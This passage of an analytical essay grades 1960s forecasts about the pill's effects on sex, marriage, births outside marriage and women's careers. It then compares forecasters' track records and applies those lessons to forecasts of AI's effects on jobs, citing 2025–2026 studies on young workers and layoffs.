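Among white women, the share of births outside marriage rose from 4.8 percent in the late 1960s to 12.2 percent in the early 1980s. If only the birth rate of unmarried women had changed, the share would have reached about 7 percent. The rest of the rise occurred because fewer women were married and wives had fewer babies. The pill contributed to the decline in wives' births.

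Among black women, the share of births outside marriage rose from 35 to 57 percent even though the birth rate of unmarried women fell by 10 percent. The doctors' forecast therefore looks right for black women by the birth rate but wrong by the share. For white women it was wrong on both measures. Legal abortion also prevented many births in these years, so we can't attribute all of the decline in the birth rate of unmarried black women to the pill.

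The national share of births outside marriage stopped rising in 2008, at about 40 percent, according to Hoffman's *Abortion, Contraception, and Non-Marital Births* (2017). It was still about 40 percent in 2023. Hoffman notes that many of these babies now have parents who live together. Unmarried mothers in 1960 were much more likely to be on their own.

### How better contraception can come with more births

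Suppose 100 single women rely on condoms. At the typical failure rate of 12 percent a year, 12 of them become pregnant within a year. If they all switch to the pill, with a failure rate of 3 percent, 3 do. It would take 400 pill users to produce 12 pregnancies. Exposure to the risk must therefore more than quadruple before switching to the pill leads to more pregnancies.

Far fewer newly active women would cancel the gain if they used no contraception. Bailey assumed that 85 percent of wives who were trying to conceive would succeed within a year. At the same risk, 11 newly active single women would have about 9 pregnancies, enough to cancel the gain from the 100 who switched. Young single women have sex less regularly than wives who are trying for a baby, so their real risk is lower. But even at half the risk, 21 or 22 women would be enough.

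As late as 1972, a national study found that three-quarters of sexually active young single women rarely or never used contraception. If the pill helped make premarital sex more acceptable, it could have raised the number of pregnancies among women who were not taking it.

Later estimates make the pill look less reliable. Hoffman cites typical yearly failure rates of 9 percent for the pill and 18 percent for the condom, so doubling exposure to the risk of pregnancy would be enough to cancel the pill's advantage. Poorer women also gained less from the pill. Beauchamp cites a study of unmarried women under 30 in 1995, in which about 7 percent of better-off pill users and 12 percent of poorer ones became pregnant in a year. On the older figures, a poor woman on the pill had about the same risk of pregnancy as a typical condom user.

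This shows only that the pill could have increased births outside marriage, not that it did. Myers's argument that additional sex offset the pill's reliability depends on the same arithmetic.

### The end of the shotgun marriage

In 1996, George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz (not Goldin's co-author) proposed another explanation, that the pill and legal abortion had increased births outside marriage by weakening the custom of shotgun marriage.

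In their model, a woman can refuse sex before marriage, agree to it in return for a promise of marriage if she becomes pregnant, or agree without that promise. The man accepts her terms or leaves to find someone else. Some women have a lot to lose from a pregnancy, such as a career. Others want a child, preferably with a husband but without one if necessary.

A made-up example shows how the custom could collapse. Suppose a relationship is worth 10 to a man, and he would lose 3 by making the promise and 2 by looking for another woman. If he makes the promise, he is left with 7.

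Suppose that before reliable contraception, 80 percent of women have too much to lose to go without a promise. A man who leaves then has at most a 20 percent chance of finding a woman who will accept him without one. He can expect at most 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 − 2 = 5.6, so he does better to promise. The women who want a child know this, so they also ask for the promise and get it.

Once the pill and legal abortion are available, the 80 percent no longer need a promise because they can avoid having a child. A man who leaves can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 − 2 = 7.4, which is better than 7, so he refuses to promise anything. The women who want a child, or who won't use contraception or abortion, must have sex without a promise or risk losing their partners, and some become single mothers. With these numbers, the custom survives until two-thirds of women stop asking for a promise, and then it breaks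 down for everyone.

The paper adds that men's sense of duty may have changed. If a woman can decide whether to have a baby, a man may feel that he can decide whether to be a father to it.

Shotgun marriages did become much rarer. Hoffman reports that from 1930 to 1964, more than half of pregnant single women aged 15 to 29 married before their first baby was born. By the mid to late 1970s fewer than a third did, and by the early 1990s only 15 percent. The share of first births outside marriage rose between 1965 and 1990, and Brookings attributes about 75 percent of the increase among white women and about 60 percent of the increase among black women to the decline in shotgun marriage. These percentages estimate how many more mothers would have been married if the custom had survived, but they don't explain why it declined.

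The timing fits the theory only roughly. Abortions among unmarried women jumped from 88,000 a year in the late 1960s to 561,000 in the early 1970s, but shotgun marriages among white women declined gradually. The authors reply that customs take time to change. Among black women, the decline began earlier and did not speed up around 1970. They suggest rising welfare benefits were responsible for this. But they reject welfare as the main explanation for the national trend, because benefits fell in the 1970s and 1980s while births outside marriage kept rising.

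Forecasts about the pill are hard to grade because the model fits the pill and abortion equally well. Even if the model is right, abortion may have caused most of the decline in shotgun marriage.

### Testing the pill by itself

Beauchamp and Pakaluk tried to measure the pill's effect separately by using the repeal of old bans on contraceptive sales. Seven states repealed their bans between 1961 and 1963, well before abortion reform. The 2014 draft of their study compares births to unmarried women across states from 1952 to 1990, allowing for a separate trend in each state.

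In the version published in 2019, they found that laws giving married women access to the pill raised the birth rate among unmarried women by 15 to 18 percent. They calculated that this was about a third of the overall increase in births outside marriage. Almost all the effect was among minority women and women whose fathers had not finished high school. Access to the pill also made women less likely to finish high school.

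Laws about wives also affected single women, because the pill was hard to confine to marriage. Arizona's supreme court narrowed that state's ban in 1962 while accepting that promoting contraceptives might lead to more sex among unmarried people. In the draft, Beauchamp and Pakaluk report that 24 percent of women surveyed in the early-repeal states had used the pill before marriage in 1964, compared with 9 percent in states that still had bans. The surveys covered only women who had since married, so the figures exclude those who stayed single.

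The study gives only limited support to Akerlof, Yellen and Katz. In the 2014 draft, the main reason for the increase was that fewer women married after having a baby, much as their theory would suggest. But Beauchamp says the published study found little evidence that the pill reduced shotgun marriages, marriages after a birth, or marriage in general. He and Pakaluk now think the pill increased births mainly by increasing sex. He suggests that the competition for men in the theory may have been weak because so many women took the pill. In a separate study, however, he found that new mothers were more likely to stay with the baby's father where states stopped funding abortions for poor women, as the theory predicts.

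A change this large between two versions of a study is a reason to treat the explanation as unsettled. The estimate also needs some caution, because the seven states had a head start of only two to four years before *Griswold* in 1965. For such a short lead to have a lasting effect, sexual customs in those states must have kept diverging after the laws became similar. That is possible, but something else about the seven states could be responsible.

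Other results point the opposite way. In the draft, giving minors access to the pill reduced births outside marriage in the same groups of women. According to *The Power of the Pill for the Next Generation*, which uses census data, early access for young single women reduced their births in the short term and raised the share of children whose mothers were married. Perhaps the pill first increased births outside marriage, because sexual customs changed before most single women could easily get it, and then reduced them once they could. This would fit the arithmetic, but none of these studies tests it directly.

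### Does the research support the encyclical?

In his 2020 article on the encyclical, Beauchamp argues that this research supports Paul VI. His best point is that Paul VI expected more people to break the moral law if contraception made it easier to do so. Economists similarly argue that the pill encouraged sex by reducing the risk of pregnancy, and Beauchamp and Pakaluk's results are consistent with that argument. The students who said the pill "just" made sex easier didn't conclude that people would therefore have more of it.

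Other parts of the argument depend on giving Paul VI's words new meanings. Beauchamp suggests that a father's failure to support or live with his children could count as "marital infidelity", even though many of these fathers never married. He also extends the warning about public authorities to the pill's unequal benefits for educated and less educated women. These may be serious harms, but a reader in 1968 would not have read the encyclical as a prediction of them.

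Beauchamp also overstates some of the evidence. He writes that Bailey found the pill lowered births to married women by at least 40 percent, but she attributed about 40 percent of the decline in those births to better contraception. He concludes that the pill "dramatically" increased births and abortions among poor single women. An increase of 15 to 18 percent in the birth rate is important, but "dramatically" seems too strong, especially given the contrary results on minors.

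The rise in births outside marriage also overstates how much sexual behavior changed. In the 1960s, one-sixth of first births to women aged 15 to 29 were to couples who had conceived before marriage and then married hurriedly. Beauchamp acknowledges that many babies born to married couples in those years were conceived before the wedding. An unmarried couple who conceived a child in 1990 but didn't marry would add to the count of births outside marriage, even though their sexual behavior was the same.

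Data can show that premarital sex became more common and started earlier, but not whether this was a "lowering" of moral standards. For a Catholic who accepts the Church's teaching, more sex outside marriage is a moral decline by definition, so by that standard Paul VI was right. Someone who judges sexual conduct by consent, honesty and the welfare of children may see no decline in the sex itself but may still worry about children who grow up poor with one parent. Marty thinks it is still arguable whether the rejection of the encyclical is to blame for later moral changes.

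The forecast about respect for women is even harder to grade, because there is no good measure of "reverence" from both before and after the pill. The shotgun marriage model gives the forecast some support, since in that model women who want commitment lose the power to insist on it. In 1964, though, Time quoted the sociologist David Riesman as saying that young men treated women as people, rather than objects, far more than they had in the 1920s. Women's later gains in law and work suggest more respect in public life, but they don't show how men treated their partners in private.

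Even if the pill did cause harm, banning it might not help. Akerlof and Yellen argue that restricting contraception and abortion would now lead to more births outside marriage, because few people would go back to abstinence. Hoffman shows that their model produces the same collapse of shotgun marriage if some women can't afford contraception or have trouble using it correctly. In that case, the obvious remedy would be to make contraception cheaper and easier to use. In one St. Louis project, women using IUDs and other long-acting methods had unintended pregnancies at one-twentieth the rate of women using the pill, patch or ring. A defender of Paul VI could reply that better contraception would weaken commitment further, and that his ban did not depend on its consequences.

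### Grades

This table treats the campus opinions as a forecast that the pill would have little effect on sexual behavior.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin: looser morals, then a retreat within decades | Right about premarital sex at first; wrong about the retreat | None given | Undecided |
| Paul VI: more infidelity | No sign of an increase | None given | Unsupported |
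| Paul VI: lower moral standards | Right about premarital sex, if more of it counts as lower standards | None given | Plausible; the pill made sex less risky |
| Paul VI: men respect women less | Can't be graded | None given | Undecided |
| Commission majority: accepting contraception would not encourage sex outside marriage | Can't be graded; the Church never accepted it | None given | Can't be graded |
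| Some doctors: fewer births outside marriage | Wrong overall; the birth rate of unmarried black women fell | None given | Possibly right for young single women with legal access |
| Campus doctors and students: little effect on sexual behavior | Wrong if they expected behavior to stay the same | Wrong if they expected behavior to stay the same | Partly right; change began before most students could get the pill |

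## Which forecasters did best and which errors recurred

Half of the sixteen forecasts in the table below got the direction of change right. Few got the size right, and hardly any fully identified the cause. The table leaves out forecasts too vague to grade. A dash means that the forecaster gave no size, date or cause to grade, or that the change never came.

| Group | Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
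|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Paul VI: looser sexual morals | Right about premarital sex | — | Right | Plausible |
| Religious | Paul VI: more infidelity | No sign of an increase | — | — | Unsupported |
| Religious | Paul VI: governments impose birth control | Right | — | Right | Partly right, but not through the pill |
| Doctors and promoters | Some doctors: fewer births outside marriage | Wrong | — | — | Possibly right for young women with legal access |
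| Doctors and promoters | Campus doctors: little effect on sex | Wrong | Wrong | Right for a few years | Partly right |
| Doctors and promoters | Promoters: fewer divorces | Wrong | Wrong | — | Probably wrong |
| Feminists | Sanger and McCormick: more control and freedom for wives | Right | — | Right | Right about births, plausible for work |
| Feminists | Steinem: women's roles change faster than men's attitudes | Right about women's roles | — | Right | Undecided |
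| Young women | In 1968: 30 percent working at 35 | Wrong | Wrong | — | — |
| Demographers and officials | Bumpass and Westoff: about 2.25 births per woman | Right | Too high | Right | Partly right |
| Demographers and officials | Notestein: fertility may fall below replacement | Right | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Demographers and officials | Westoff and Ryder: class differences close | Wrong | Wrong | — | Wrong |
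| Demographers and officials | Davis and Blake: high American growth unless people want fewer children | Wrong | Wrong | — | Partly right |
| Demographers and officials | Census Bureau: 280 to 356 million Americans in 2000 | Right | Just inside the range | Right | Wrong |
| Demographers and officials | Draper: hundreds of millions starve within a decade | Wrong | Wrong | — | Partly right; more food was the main remedy |
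| Journalists | Time: the pill slows population growth and relieves hunger | Right about slower growth | Overstated | — | Mostly wrong; other methods did more |

### Comparing the groups

Paul VI got the direction right in two of three forecasts, the feminists in two of two, the demographers and officials in three of six, and the doctors and promoters in none of three. These numbers are far too small to rank the groups. Someone choosing between "rise" and "fall" by coin toss would get at least two of three right half the time, and all three wrong one time in eight. Paul VI's forecasts also all come from one paragraph of an encyclical, and only one forecast comes from journalists.

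Sanger and McCormick did well, as May concluded, but part of their forecast was easy. They predicted that a reliable contraceptive would give wives more control over childbearing, which is little more than predicting that it would work. Their harder prediction was that this control would free women in the rest of their lives, and the evidence that it did is only suggestive.

The doctors were right about their own patients, but they forecast births outside marriage badly because those births also depended on women they rarely saw.

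Demographers and officials look worse than they should because they gave numbers. They made six of the ten forecasts that were specific enough to grade for size. Only Notestein and the Census Bureau got the size right, and the bureau did so because its errors canceled out. Paul VI never gave a size, so he could not get it wrong. Notestein has the best grades in the table, but he hedged his forecast and made it in 1970, after births had been falling for 13 years.

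Most errors about the size of changes in the United States were underestimates, including those by the young women of 1968 and by Bumpass and Westoff. Draper and Time exaggerated, but they were writing about the world.

### If abortion caused the delays

If Myers is right that legal abortion rather than the pill let large numbers of young women delay marriage and motherhood, only the grades for mechanism change, because the other grades don't depend on what caused the delay.

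| Forecast | Mechanism grade above | Grade if Myers is right |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters: fewer divorces | Probably wrong | Wrong; the pill didn't give couples more time to choose |
| Some doctors: fewer births outside marriage | Possibly right for young women with legal access | Doubtful even for them |
| Sanger and McCormick: control and freedom | Right about births, plausible for work | Right about wives' births, weaker for work |
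| Bumpass and Westoff: about 2.25 births | Partly right | Right mainly about the 1960s |
| Paul VI: looser sexual morals | Plausible | Somewhat stronger |
| Campus doctors: little effect on sex | Partly right | Somewhat weaker |

On Myers's account, the pill's promoters look less accurate and Paul VI looks somewhat more accurate, because she thinks the pill led more teenagers to have sex. That is the weakest part of her argument, so it improves his record only a little. Notestein's forecast holds up just as well, because he had named legal abortion as well as better contraceptives. Her account also doesn't undermine the evidence that the pill affected births among married women, because that effect appeared before abortion reform.

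### The errors that recurred

The forecasters made six errors repeatedly:

- They treated approval as access, as *U.S. News and World Report* did in 1966 when it wrote as if all women could get the pill, though few colleges would prescribe it to single students.
- They assumed that behavior would stay the same when the risk fell, as the doctors did who expected fewer births outside marriage.
- They ignored indirect effects, so nobody asked whether a woman who never took the pill might find it harder to get a promise of marriage.
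- They ignored other changes that worked alongside the pill, as promoters did when they forecast fewer divorces without allowing for higher wages or easier divorce laws.
- They expected the same effect on every class, as Westoff and Ryder did when they predicted that better contraception would close the gap between more and less educated women.
- They forecast only the outcomes they already cared about, so officials discussed population and clergy discussed morals, but hardly anyone discussed law schools.

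The last error may have been the most serious, although it lowered no forecaster's grade. Women's later marriage and their move into the professions were among the largest changes of the period, but neither is in the table because there were so few forecasts to grade.

People who confuse approval with access expect change too soon, while ignoring indirect effects leads forecasters to underestimate long-run change. This helps explain why campus doctors could look right in 1966 and wrong by 1980.

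### Would extending the trends have worked better?

A forecaster in 1960 could have ignored the pill and assumed that the trends of the 1950s would continue. For this forecast, the table uses the trends in wives' work from 1955 to 1960, births to unmarried women from 1950 to 1960, and births per woman from 1957 to 1960. Divorce and women's share of law students were roughly flat.

| Outcome | Trend continued | Rival forecast | What happened | Which was closer |
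|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wives in the labor force, 1980 | 45.5% | Young women in 1968: 30% working at 35 | About 50% of wives; about two-thirds of those women at 35 | Trend |
| Births to unmarried women, 1980 | 7.9% of births | Some doctors: fewer | 18% | Trend |
| Divorces per 1,000 married women, about 1980 | About 9 | Promoters: fewer | About 23 | Trend, though badly wrong |
| Births per woman, 1976 | 3.0 | Bumpass and Westoff: about 2.25 | 1.74 | Bumpass and Westoff |
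| Women among first-year law students, about 1980 | About 4% | None | More than a third | No rival forecast |

The trend rule would have been more accurate than the people who hoped the pill would reduce divorce and births outside marriage, and than the young women who underestimated their own careers. But every change in the table was larger than the rule implied. The rule would have been useless for premarital sex, because nobody had reliable yearly figures to extend.

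Bumpass and Westoff had ten more years of data than someone forecasting in 1960. If they had extended the trend from 1960 to 1970 in a straight line, they would have predicted 1.78 births per woman in 1976, which is almost exactly right. But extending the same line to 2000 gives minus one birth per woman, so the method works only if the forecaster knows when to stop extending the line.

Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Theory Improve Population Forecasts?*, describes the same problem over a longer period. Fertility in many rich countries fell from about 1870 to 1935, and forecasters did reasonably well by assuming that each year's decline would continue. They then assumed the decline was complete, missed the baby boom, and were slow to accept it even when it was under way. He writes that turning points are "what one misses without secure knowledge of causes".

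Knowing the causes may not be enough, however. Keyfitz points out that a demographer who knows exactly how income affects fertility still can't forecast births without forecasting income. Similarly, someone in 1960 who knew the exact effects of early access to the pill would still have had to foresee that a dispute over the voting age would give so many young women access.

"The trend continues" can also mean different things. If the United States had added as many people in each later decade as it did in the 1950s, it would have had 291 million people in 2000. If it had grown by the same percentage each decade, it would have had 354 million. The census counted 281 million, so adding a fixed number each decade came much closer. For the world, that method gives 5.1 billion, the same as the RAND panel's median, and constant percentage growth gives 6.4 billion. The actual figure was 6.1 billion,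 so constant percentage growth came closer.

### How other forecasters have done

The pill's forecasters predicted the direction of change correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance. More detailed predictions are harder to get right by luck. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes Arb Research's search of 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

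The three writers scored a combined 51 percent on forecasts of what technology would be able to do, but only 35 percent on forecasts of how it would interact with the economy or culture. The forecasts about the pill are much closer to the second kind.

These scores leave out predictions that were ambiguous or nearly right. Luu objects that near misses should count as wrong, and that Arb Research gave full credit to some predictions that said only that something "may well" happen. If all 69 ambiguous and near-miss predictions counted as wrong, the writers' combined score would fall from 44 to 37 percent.

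Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of futurists by reading their predictions strictly, though he gave credit when a prediction came true for the wrong reason. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu also graded some more accurate forecasters, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, at about 50 percent, but he chose them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. His scores for futurists differ greatly from Arb Research's scores for science fiction writers, partly because the two graded different people and partly because they used different grading rules, so a forecaster could not safely use either set of scores as a base rate elsewhere.

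Luu found errors much like those in forecasts about the pill, including seeing only a technology's benefits or only its harms. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, often called a trend important just before it stopped. Ehrlich forecast mass starvation for the 1970s, and when it didn't come, he changed the date to "1970s and 1980s".

Overconfidence is a separate problem from inaccuracy. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) is a well-known book of professional forecasts. A later study judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate, which might be respectable for difficult predictions. But Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener presented the forecasts with 90 to 95 percent confidence, which would make the two badly overconfident. Karnofsky, though, thinks overconfident forecasters can still have something useful to say.

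In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for systematic studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new one. He gives no overall accuracy rate. Most of the studies had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results.

More recent studies do compare forecasters with simple rules. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams about three years of past data in 2020 and asked them to forecast up to 12 monthly measures for the United States, up to a year ahead. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The researchers compared the teams' forecasts with the past average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from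 the latest value and adds changes like those seen before. The social scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 measures. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams, they did so on five.

Overall, the social scientists did no better than 802 members of the public. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied only on theory or intuition, and simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Like the pill's forecasters, the teams often expected too little change.

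This test was unusually hard because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many of the trends. The main error score also compared the social scientists' errors in the pandemic year with a simple rule's errors in calmer years, which made the social scientists look worse. Some of the measures were doubtful, such as life satisfaction estimated from Twitter posts. The results are a better guide to forecasting in a crisis than to forecasting family life over 20 years.

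*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) also supports simple methods. The researchers built models to predict whether a technological capability would advance in a given year, and tested them on 2,393 predictions covering 2005 to 2023. A model with four measures of each capability's past record usually did better than one that also had twenty measures of the products on the market. The larger model was also overconfident when it gave high probabilities. But the study covers technical advances, which may be easier to predict from their history than social effects.

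Experts can sometimes forecast well over long periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock calls it surprising that specialists could still tell likely nuclear states from unlikely ones 25 years ahead.

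The study has serious weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and the experts had little time to think. The result also depends on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out that the study covers only two slow-moving topics. Demographers in the 1960s also specialized in something that usually changes slowly, but they were forecasting close to a turning point.

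A more recent tournament, which began in 2022, had 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions looked no more than about three years ahead, so the results are weak evidence of which group would do better over the decades it took for the pill's effects to appear.

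## Using the record to forecast the social effects of AI

Forecasts about AI and the pill share some subjects, including careers, private life and the duties of governments. How much the pill's record can help forecast AI's effects depends on how similar the two technologies are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The pill was one product with one function. Manufacturers lowered the doses over the years, but a pill sold in 1990 did the same job as one sold in 1960. AI systems write software, answer customers' complaints, help with homework and keep lonely people company, and each use has its own users, competitors and laws. A forecast about the effects of "AI" is therefore much vaguer than one about the pill, but a forecast about a single use, such as AI in call centers, is about as specific as one about the pill.

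AI also improves fast enough to make a forecast out of date within a year or two. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, so any forecast about programmers based on what AI could do in 2023 soon relied on outdated evidence.

AI has also spread faster than the pill did. About 11 million women worldwide were taking the pill in 1967, seven years after the FDA approved it. More than a billion people use AI now, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The figures aren't quite comparable, since women took the pill almost every day and many people use AI only occasionally. Nobody needs a prescription for a chatbot, so assuming that people can get a technology as soon as it is released is a smaller mistake with AI than it was with the pill.

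Later researchers could study the pill's effects by comparing states that gave young women access at different times. ChatGPT reached every American state at once, so economists instead compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, or firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm may both adopt it and hire more people because the firm is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may act in anticipation of AI, and that its effects can spread beyond the firms that use it. Causal claims about AI may therefore be even harder to grade than those about the pill, which economists still dispute after 60 years.

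Half of the sixteen graded forecasts about the pill got the direction right, but that figure can't serve as a base rate for forecasts about AI because it comes from a single, very different technology. The pill is more useful as a source of questions to ask about AI, such as which people it will affect even if they never use it.

### Will the effects lag behind the technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which draw on their joint paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation, meaning a product people can use. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what it makes possible.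 Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products because a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

The pill fits this account, since most students couldn't get it until about ten years after its approval.

Some evidence from 2026 fits too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, citing a Census Bureau survey, put the share of American workplaces using AI at 25.0 percent. The share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing, but growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, declared a decade ago that radiology would one day no longer need humans, and that the number of American radiologists has since grown by 10 percent.

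*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start puts AI in the same class as past technologies. AI might help build its own successors, which would speed up its progress. It might also do some of the slow work of diffusion, such as rewriting a company's old software so that new tools can run on it.

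There is also evidence for this side. The 25.0 percent of workplaces using AI is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Of the adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. If other workers come to use AI as Anthropic's staff do, its effects could grow quickly even without better models. But the staff may have tasks that suit AI unusually well, and they have reasons to think highly of it.

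The lag probably depends on the outcome. A lonely person can start talking to a chatbot immediately, but a law firm that wants fewer junior lawyers has to change how it trains future senior lawyers. The pill reduced births to married women within about five years, but its effects on careers took 20 years or more to appear.

### What people are forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's median forecasts for 2030 on work, electricity and companionship. These are better than most forecasts about the pill because each specifies an outcome, a date and a size. In a later round, the panel forecast what would follow from rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth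 Without Happiness*). Those forecasts are conditional, like *Time*'s about the pill and hunger, so nobody can grade them if the progress doesn't come.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared what experts and the public expected from AI over the next 20 years. Only 17 percent of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 56 percent of the experts. The public was also much more pessimistic about jobs.

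Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about work in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). In October 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but that most of the layoffs would probably not come until a recession. Lichtenberg explains in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that companies have tended to save such cuts for downturns.

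| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI assists in 18% of US work hours | 2030 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI uses 7% of US electricity | 2030 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI gives 15% of adults daily companionship | 2030 |
| Experts in Pew's survey, 2025 | 39% expect fewer jobs | About 2045 |
| Public in Pew's survey, 2025 | 64% expect fewer jobs | About 2045 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
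| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | One in 11 workers displaced | No date found |

Pew's percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 39 percent of experts expect fewer jobs, the average expert might think the chance of fewer jobs is 20 percent or 60 percent.

Sacher and colleagues also asked why people disagree about unemployment. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. In 1965 almost everyone agreed that the pill prevented pregnancy but still misjudged what people would do with it, which suggests that both groups may be paying too little attention to how people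 will use AI.

### What has happened so far

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is not yet wrong. But the government put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the rate would have to more than double in three and a half years for the forecast to come true. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs will be harder to check, because there is no agreed count of them.

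Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses jobs that companies left empty or never advertised. It could also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

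The monthly numbers also vary too much to show a trend. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 planned job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month. In October it counted 1,265, so extrapolating from either month would have produced a bad forecast.

AI has also created construction jobs, which few of the best-known forecasts about AI and employment mentioned. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centers are 319,000 above the normal trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

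The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The more exposed jobs now have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if employment had grown equally in both groups, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap. The main cause of the gap is weaker hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss.

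This is a difference-in-differences comparison, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons of states that changed their laws. The more exposed jobs might have fallen behind even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two groups of jobs had sometimes moved apart before ChatGPT, and that the gap shrinks when they control for education. They present the figures as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect.

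Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason for caution. They measured how far young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind other young workers, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. They found a relative decline of about 16 percent by late 2025, but also declines of about 15 and 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs after those recessions, but did not clearly lose them this time. In a second government survey, the decline was about 12 percent by one method and only 2 percent by another.

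These results are compatible with a real but narrow effect on new workers, and they are early. Four years after the FDA approved the pill, nobody could have seen its effect on law schools, because the women it would affect were still children or could not yet get it.

### A procedure for forecasting

The following steps are meant to prevent the errors that recurred in forecasts about the pill.

1. **State the outcome, the population and the date.** Say whether the forecast is a trend claim or a causal claim.
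2. **Start from the trend.** Extend it in more than one way, since the choice can matter a lot.
3. **Separate five stages:** what the technology can do (capability), who can get it (access), who uses it (use), how people change their behavior, and how governments and other institutions respond.
4. **Ask whom it affects without their using it.**
5. **Look for outcomes that nobody is discussing.**
6. **Widen the range.** People who think about a forecast for long enough usually become too sure of it.
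7. **Set a date for review.** Write it down with the forecast.

Call centers make a good example because people have made bold forecasts about them and there are figures to check those forecasts against. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. As quoted, the forecast has no date, so it can never be proved wrong.

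In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. How far below that peak will it be in December 2028? The adjustments and probabilities that follow are meant to illustrate the method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

### Stating the forecast and extending the trend

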